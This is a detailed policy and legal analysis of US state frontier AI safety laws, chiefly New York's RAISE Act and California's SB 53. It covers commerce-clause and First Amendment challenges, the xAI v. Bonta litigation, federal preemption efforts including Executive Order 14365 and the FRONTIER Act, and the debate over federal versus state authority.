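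Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* argues that the pork case doesn't fit AI. A farmer can build a separate pen for California's pigs, but training a separate frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. A state that changes how companies train their models therefore changes the product for everyone. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than older products were.

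Frazier's point about cost is a good objection to a law that dictates how to train a model. It would have applied in part to the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, because a company whose model was too risky would have had to change it or keep it out of New York. The final Act doesn't require any change to a model, so a company can sell the same model in every state.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, proposes a different test, an "obstruction doctrine" based on whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The proposal relies on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a bus line to Oregon because the route already had enough service. That precedent may help New York more than its critics. The Supreme Court objected that Washington was suppressing competition, not protecting road safety. New York's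 filing rule has a safety purpose, and the Act does not let the regulator turn a company away because the market is full.

### Free speech

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the First Amendment applies. The outcome often depends on which of three tests a court chooses. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests and the cases that have unsettled them.

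| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict scrutiny** | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | California's reports on social media moderation: blocked |
| **Central Hudson** | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | California's training-data law: not blocked so far |
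| **Zauderer** | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | A city's notice about radiation from mobile phones: upheld |

The test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. For years, courts applied this lenient test to most factual disclosures that states required of businesses.

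*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required pregnancy centers that oppose abortion to post notices, including one about state-funded services such as abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now argue that other disclosures are controversial. Some have won by pointing to scientific disagreement, as in cases over cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods.

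The two rulings most relevant to AI came in 2024 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but held that this law went further by making companies address fraught political topics. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that made online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. The court did not treat those assessments as commercial speech, because they required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk".

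#### Published frameworks and risk reports

Parts of New York's section 1421 seem to request policies that companies already have. A framework describes what the company does, such as how it secures unreleased weights and who decides whether to release a model. According to the Act's findings, the major developers already publish such documents. A company can also write its framework in its own words. If it thinks its model poses almost no biological risk, it can say so and explain why, whereas a company that must print a cancer warning can't.

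Other parts resemble the child-safety assessments. A large developer has to define when a model's abilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", assess its models against that definition and publish a summary of the results. This requires judgment as well as facts, and experts disagree about the subject. The glyphosate and acrylamide rulings show that a scientific dispute can be enough to lose the lenient test. The state could therefore lose it despite having a sensible argument that nerve gas, unlike hate speech, is not a political topic and that nobody's opinions are at risk of censorship.

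The state might also struggle to show that the reports are commercial speech. Information about training data can help a customer choose between two chatbots, but a summary of how well a model can help with a pathogen mostly serves people who will never buy the model. Some customers care, such as a hospital or bank that doesn't want to depend on a model the government might withdraw, so the reports still have a weak link to the market.

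If a court applied strict scrutiny, New York could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would be harder to justify making the company tell the public rather than a regulator in confidence. As a fallback, section 1429 of the Act lets the state's AI office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. But confidentiality might not be enough. In *NetChoice*, the court blocked a requirement for child-safety assessments even though they went to the attorney general on request and stayed out of public records.

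A requirement to follow a safety plan is easier to defend than a requirement to publish one, since governments routinely regulate what companies do. Requirements to report incidents are also easier to defend than requirements to produce risk assessments, because incident reports mostly record events.

The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk raises a separate free-speech problem. States may punish misleading advertisements, but the ban has no exception for political speech, so it could apply to an opinion article in which a chief executive argues that fears of AI-enabled pandemics are exaggerated. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals, which shows that false statements outside commerce have some constitutional protection. The Act's defense for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces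 the risk to protected speech, and a court could limit the ban to commercial claims.

#### The challenge to California's training-data law

The closest case now in the courts concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in the federal court for the Central District of California shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The company raised claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

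On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use or rely on. But he declined to apply *Zauderer*, noting that the Supreme Court had applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, he found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. He also warned that xAI might still win.

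xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo other disclosure laws, including ones already in force. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief on California's side in July. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief's argument that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

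The appeal judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

A win for California would help SB 53 but not guarantee that it survives, since listing data sources requires less judgment than assessing the risk of a biological attack. A loss would seriously threaten SB 53, because Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal trial courts in California. Federal trial courts in New York are bound by the Second Circuit, which has been more receptive to such laws. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labels for products containing mercury, even though the labels were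 meant to inform buyers and protect the environment, not to correct deceptive advertising.

Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that AI transparency laws remain viable but need careful drafting. They recommend asking companies for facts instead of judgments and tying each disclosure to a product. New York's framework rule follows that advice only in part. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to publish test scores and the safeguards they used, without making them describe the overall danger, but the public would then have to interpret the scores.

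### Foreign affairs

The president's foreign policy can sometimes displace state law without an act of Congress. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), California had required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could claim unpaid benefits. The president had reached agreements with Germany and other countries favoring the settlement of such claims through an international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with that policy.

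Like New York's section 1428, the law in that case required disclosure, and no federal statute expressly overrode it. Section 1428 could require a Chinese AI developer to name its main owners before offering a frontier model in the state. If the president agreed with China that only the two governments would exchange such information, the developer could argue that New York was undermining the agreement.

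Without such an agreement, the argument is weak. The RAISE Act doesn't single out any country, and a general wish to stay ahead of China is much vaguer than a negotiated settlement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also described *Garamendi* and similar cases as involving a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents settled claims against foreign governments or nationals.

Frazier makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on any agreement. He thinks the regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" with the national government because AI poses threats to national security, including bioweapons. He would leave states to police how people use AI within their borders. His position has appeal as policy because only the federal government has the intelligence and reach to deal with a global threat.

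As constitutional law, Frazier's argument is too broad, because it would also rule out accepted state powers. Frazier lists contagions among the emergencies that the founders gave to the national government, but in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) Chief Justice John Marshall listed quarantine and health laws among the powers that states kept. States also punish people who make biological weapons, and those laws are generally accepted as valid even though terrorism is a national problem.

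### Why the laws remain untested

Nobody has tested the RAISE Act in court, partly because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Courts can also decline to rule on a challenge that comes too early. In the 1983 reactor case, the Supreme Court refused to rule on a second California provision because nobody knew whether state officials would ever use it to stop a plant. A challenge to New York's filing rule would probably not have this problem, because the rule has a fixed date and applies to every large developer. A challenge to the phrase "in detail" might have to wait until the attorney general rejected a developer's framework.

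SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. Bullock observed in November 2025 that companies themselves could sue over burdensome state AI laws, and he took the lack of suits against the most notable ones as a sign that the legal arguments were weak. That is fair but limited evidence, because a company might also decide that compliance is cheaper than a lawsuit, or that suing to hide its safety plans would look terrible. The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws and has already joined the challenge to Colorado's, so it could bring the first case against a frontier law before any developer does.

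### Federal activity and secret information

A state can't regulate the federal government directly. The principle goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. New York's drafters avoided this problem by limiting "developers" to nongovernmental bodies and excluding lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

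The exclusion is incomplete because two kinds of critical safety incident don't depend on that definition: unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, when either causes death or injury. If a company lost control of a model during classified work for the Pentagon and someone was hurt as a result, the company would apparently still have to report it to New York within 72 hours.

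Federal secrecy law might forbid the company to write the incident report. New York lets developers redact a published framework or transparency report to protect national security or comply with federal law, which also prevents conflicts with export controls on technical data. But the redaction clause covers only documents published under section 1421, not incident reports. If the two laws conflicted, federal law would prevail over the state's reporting duty. It would be simpler for New York to extend the redaction clause to incident reports.

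Redactions also make the state's work harder. The company initially decides what to remove, and it has to explain a redaction only as far as security allows. The Act doesn't expressly let the regulator demand the full text. The attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit, but the federal government might intervene to keep secrets out of court.

State officials can get security clearances through a program set up by a 2010 executive order, but federal agencies still decide what classified information to share with them.

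### The federal-equivalence clause

Section 1422 lets New York accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. The process has several steps:

1. The state's AI office adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
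2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then complies with New York's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal one. It must send the office a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it reports to federal officials.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates New York's Act.
5. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

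Because the clause includes guidance documents, New York could give legal force to a voluntary federal standard. If the Commerce Department published good but nonbinding guidance on reporting incidents, a developer could choose to follow it in New York, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer violated it. The federal framework for reviewing models would be a poor candidate because it is secret, and the office would have to show that the framework's terms matched New York's.

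The clause makes a conflict between the two governments less likely, because a developer can satisfy both with one set of reports. It covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still need a framework, transparency reports and a disclosure statement. It also wouldn't protect the Act if Congress reserved the whole field for federal law.

### Staff, published weights and borders

The new center at Binghamton University could eventually let New York rely less on what companies tell it. The center will test AI systems, develop security techniques, and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

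Its researchers can test any model the public can use. To find out what a closed model can do without its safeguards, they would need the developer's help, which the RAISE Act doesn't require. The office's power to add rules concerns reporting and publication, so requiring access to an unreleased model would probably take new legislation. A state laboratory would also have to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests.

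Published model weights are a more basic limit because nobody can recall them. New York could sue a foreign developer that had enough connection with the state, but a penalty would have little effect on a company with no American assets, because foreign courts usually refuse to enforce another government's fines. Federal officials can at least negotiate with the developer's government or impose sanctions.

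Harm from AI-enabled weapons can also cross state and national borders. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the victims to be New Yorkers, so a company must consider a possible attack in Ohio or France. People there benefit from New York's rules without paying for them. But New Yorkers could still die from a pathogen that someone elsewhere made with a model that New York can't regulate.

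This spillover is a strong practical argument for a national law, and eventually an international one, but a much weaker argument for stopping the states in the meantime. Under a balancing test that counts only local benefits, protecting people in Ohio might not count in New York's favor, but a dangerous pandemic would almost certainly reach New York too.

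## Attempts to override state laws

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by statute, but as of early December 2026 it has not done so. The White House and Republicans in Congress have tried for about a year and a half to override state AI laws, through legislation and other means. Most of their attempts covered state AI laws in general. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act deals most directly with catastrophic risk. It would replace the state rules with federal ones, but its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

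### The moratorium and the executive order

By June 2025 the House had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced every state AI law, except generally applicable ones, with "essentially nothing". It would have stopped SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. As an act of Congress, it would have had a firmer legal basis than the White House's later attempts.

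Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to object to the moratorium (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from a budget bill. That November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Republicans then tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but dropped it in early December after objections from 36 state attorneys general and others.

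About a week later, on 11 December, Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025). A president can direct federal agencies this way but can't repeal a state statute, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and new policy positions from agencies.

The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force can sue, but a state law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose the part of their funding from a federal broadband program that is not for building networks. The order limits this penalty to what federal law allows, and a state that accepts the loss can keep its AI law.

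Federal agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already has an "onerous" law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This is the closest the order comes to stopping enforcement of a state law without a court ruling, but it works only if the state wants the money enough to sign.

The order never mentions catastrophic risk, but parts of it cover the kind of requirements the frontier laws impose. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information", and the frontier laws mostly require disclosure and reporting. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Congress created that agency to regulate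 communications, so a rule for AI developers would face the obvious challenge in court that it exceeds the agency's authority.

Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws, with exceptions for laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The order did not require an exception for laws on catastrophic risk, although it allowed for more exceptions to be added.

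Governor Hochul of New York still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

The clearest federal attack on a single frontier safety bill was a letter that the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent to the majority leader of Utah's Senate on 12 February 2026. The letter was about HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill on catastrophic risk and child safety. The office was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

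The letter had no legal force, but it probably contributed to HB 286's failure. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed within a month of the letter. The letter also seems inconsistent with the executive order's promise to spare child safety laws, since the bill would have required child protection plans. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

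xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits therefore set no precedent that the administration could use against a state law on frontier AI.

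The FTC then took up Colorado's law, voting 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends, even to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) wrote that a state law requiring such distortion would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

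Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposed statement as guidance, not a rule. The statement could deter companies from complying with a state law, but it could not void the law. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law and that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive. The argument about deception is strong if a company tells customers how it complies, because the FTC's theory depends on concealment.

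This proposal poses little risk to the frontier laws because they do not require a model to give any particular answer. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue under the statement, so a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent should also be acceptable.

### The White House framework and the three-year freeze

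On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to keep states out of areas "better suited to the Federal Government" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, and decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI.

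The framework was only a recommendation to Congress. It made no exception for catastrophic risk, which is an obvious candidate for federal rather than state regulation. But it also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so Congress could have followed it by removing the states' weapons rules without assigning any agency to replace them.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, offered a replacement draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and, in exchange, set federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish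 federalizing these laws from preempting them.

The freeze would have gone well beyond those three laws. Bullock thinks courts would have asked whether a state law regulated development in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, he argues, the draft would almost certainly have voided a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have voided laws on children's chatbots that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model.

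Bullock supported a narrower trade in which federal rules on catastrophic risk would replace state rules on the same subject. He worried most that the freeze would block laws states had not yet written. It would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expects more capable models to make stronger laws politically possible.

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned in their letter that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*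 (2026).

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would void

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a narrower preemption clause, but this one has no expiry date. Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer discloses to a state, the public or anyone else about catastrophic risk, including its safety practices and test results.
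- **Auditing and verification:** outside assessments of how a developer handles that risk.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to any government body about safety or security incidents.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The clause would leave little of the final version of New York's RAISE Act in force.

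| Duty or right in New York | Covered area | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework and transparency reports** | Risk transparency | Void |
| **Follow the framework** | None directly | No required framework left to follow |
| **Send the state summaries of internal risk** | Risk transparency | Void |
| **Report critical safety incidents** | Incident reporting | Void |
| **Register, name owners and pay a fee** | Auditing and verification | Probably void |
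| **Make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk** | Arguably risk transparency | Unclear |
| **Victims' right to sue for negligence** | None | Survives |

Registration is an odd fit for the bill's auditing category, but the clause explicitly covers any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. New York could argue that the clause covers only requirements related to reducing catastrophic risk, while its registration form asks for a company's owners, offices and contacts. That argument would probably fail, because the state registers these companies to reduce catastrophic risk.

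Four savings clauses would protect other state powers. States could enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence law and criminal laws on weapons. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they didn't impose duties on developers for training, testing or release. They could also protect minors and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

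New York could use the purchasing exception to refuse to buy chatbots from any company that doesn't publish a detailed framework, but this wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want the state's business.

In return, New York would get federal duties that are stricter than its own in several ways. State attorneys general who opt in could sue to enforce the bill's transparency and verification rules. However, the US attorney general could pause a state's case under the verification rules by suing over the same violations. The pause would end if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a company might therefore sue and then settle cheaply.

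The drafting leaves several other problems:

- **The word "new" is ambiguous.** It could mean duties beyond those in the federal Act, or duties that states create after it passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive. The ban on "enforcing" such laws and the sponsors' summary both favor the first reading, but Congress could settle the matter by deleting the word.
- **The state rules would end before the federal ones begin.** Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but section 9 has no delayed start. For up to a year, no law might require a framework.
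- **Smaller models could fall between the two systems.** The federal duties apply only to frontier models, but the ban on state incident rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". A state apparently could not make the developer of a small protein-design model report a theft, even though no federal rule would require it either.
- **The strictest kind of state law might survive.** A ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047, isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that it conflicts with a federal system in which licensed verifiers and the Commerce Secretary judge the danger, and they might win. But it would be strange for a bill to void California's disclosure duties and leave a release ban open to argument.

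SB 53's protections for whistleblowers also seem to fall outside the three areas, because they concern what employees disclose, not what the developer does.

### Trahan's revision and the midterm elections

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes section 9 to floor preemption. The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text.

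Some state rules would be easy to compare with the federal duties if those duties stay as they were in July. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would override California's 15-day deadline. New York's rule on stolen model weights would also be overridden, because it applies only after someone is hurt. If Massachusetts enacts its proposal to require public risk evaluations every 120 days, that requirement would probably remain in force, because federal verifiers would report only every six months, and only to the company and the government.

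New York's registration form is harder to judge, because the state learns from it who controls a private company, but it doesn't obviously make anyone safer. The final bill should specify whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and who compares them. If a federal official decides, an administration that dislikes state AI laws could find many of them less protective. If courts decide, companies and states may wait years for rulings.

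The midterm elections improved the chances of Trahan's revision in Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democrats will take control in January 2027, when Trahan will have to reintroduce her bill. Obernolte has not signed on to her changes.

Trump will still be president, and a federal floor is close to the opposite of the single standard he has demanded. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Jung argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, which is now true of a federal floor as well.

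### Which level of government should act

In the 2025 executive order, Trump argued for one national rule, saying that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to beat foreign rivals. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, also wants a "harmonized national approach". But he told a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective."

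Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. That conflict is a real difficulty, but it has nothing to do with weapons, and the three frontier laws contain nothing like it. The argument about start-ups also applies much better to other AI laws, because the frontier laws' main duties fall on large companies.

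In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion (94%) coming from extra tax revenue. He reasoned that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

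The projected savings depend heavily on those assumptions. Federal taxes usually take about 17% of the country's output, so $561 billion in extra revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, most of the savings shrink by about half. If companies are slow to adopt AI mainly because they lack trained staff or don't trust the results, preemption would do little to speed adoption.

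The estimate is even less informative about the frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and when it published the figure, SB 53 was the only one specifically on frontier safety. That law puts duties on the company that trains a model, not on the hospital or bank that adopts it. Replacing it with the FRONTIER Act would also create new federal costs, including audits and licensed verifiers. Federal budget savings are also only part of the comparison, since a single catastrophic cyberattack could cost more than a billion dollars.

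EPIC argues that states have learned from one another's AI laws and that Congress can learn from them too. It says that preempting state laws before Congress has enacted its own protections would leave a regulatory gap. The 203 legislators similarly warned that a freeze would keep them from responding as AI advanced quickly. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, does not oppose a national law. He said on the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

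The history of the frontier laws supports the view of states as laboratories for policy. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. States can also find out whether companies file reports on time and whether auditors are any good. But they can't easily find out which law prevents more attacks, because catastrophic attacks are so rare that California could have a much better law than Illinois for ten years without anyone noticing a difference in deaths.

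Fiefia signed the legislators' letter, but his position is between the other two: he would divide authority by type of harm. He said on the panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

His own bill, HB 286, covers the catastrophic risks he would leave to the federal government. That is consistent if the bill is a stopgap, and he defended state action on the grounds that Congress had not acted. Section 9 as introduced comes close to the split he favors between federal and state responsibilities, since it would void HB 286's requirements for catastrophic risk plans and incident reports but keep those for child protection plans.

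All three panelists agreed that AI needs more oversight. They disagreed mainly about what states may do before Congress acts, and whether a federal law should set a maximum or a minimum standard. The first question depends partly on how soon Congress will act. Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. States, by contrast, enacted three frontier AI laws in a little over nine months.

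The second depends on how well each government can regulate. Bullock, who opposed the June draft's broad preemption, still thinks the federal government has far more capacity to write and enforce complex technical rules. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard. The department might not have set a demanding one, though. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. A weak federal standard would prevent states from requiring more if it were a maximum, but not if it were a minimum.
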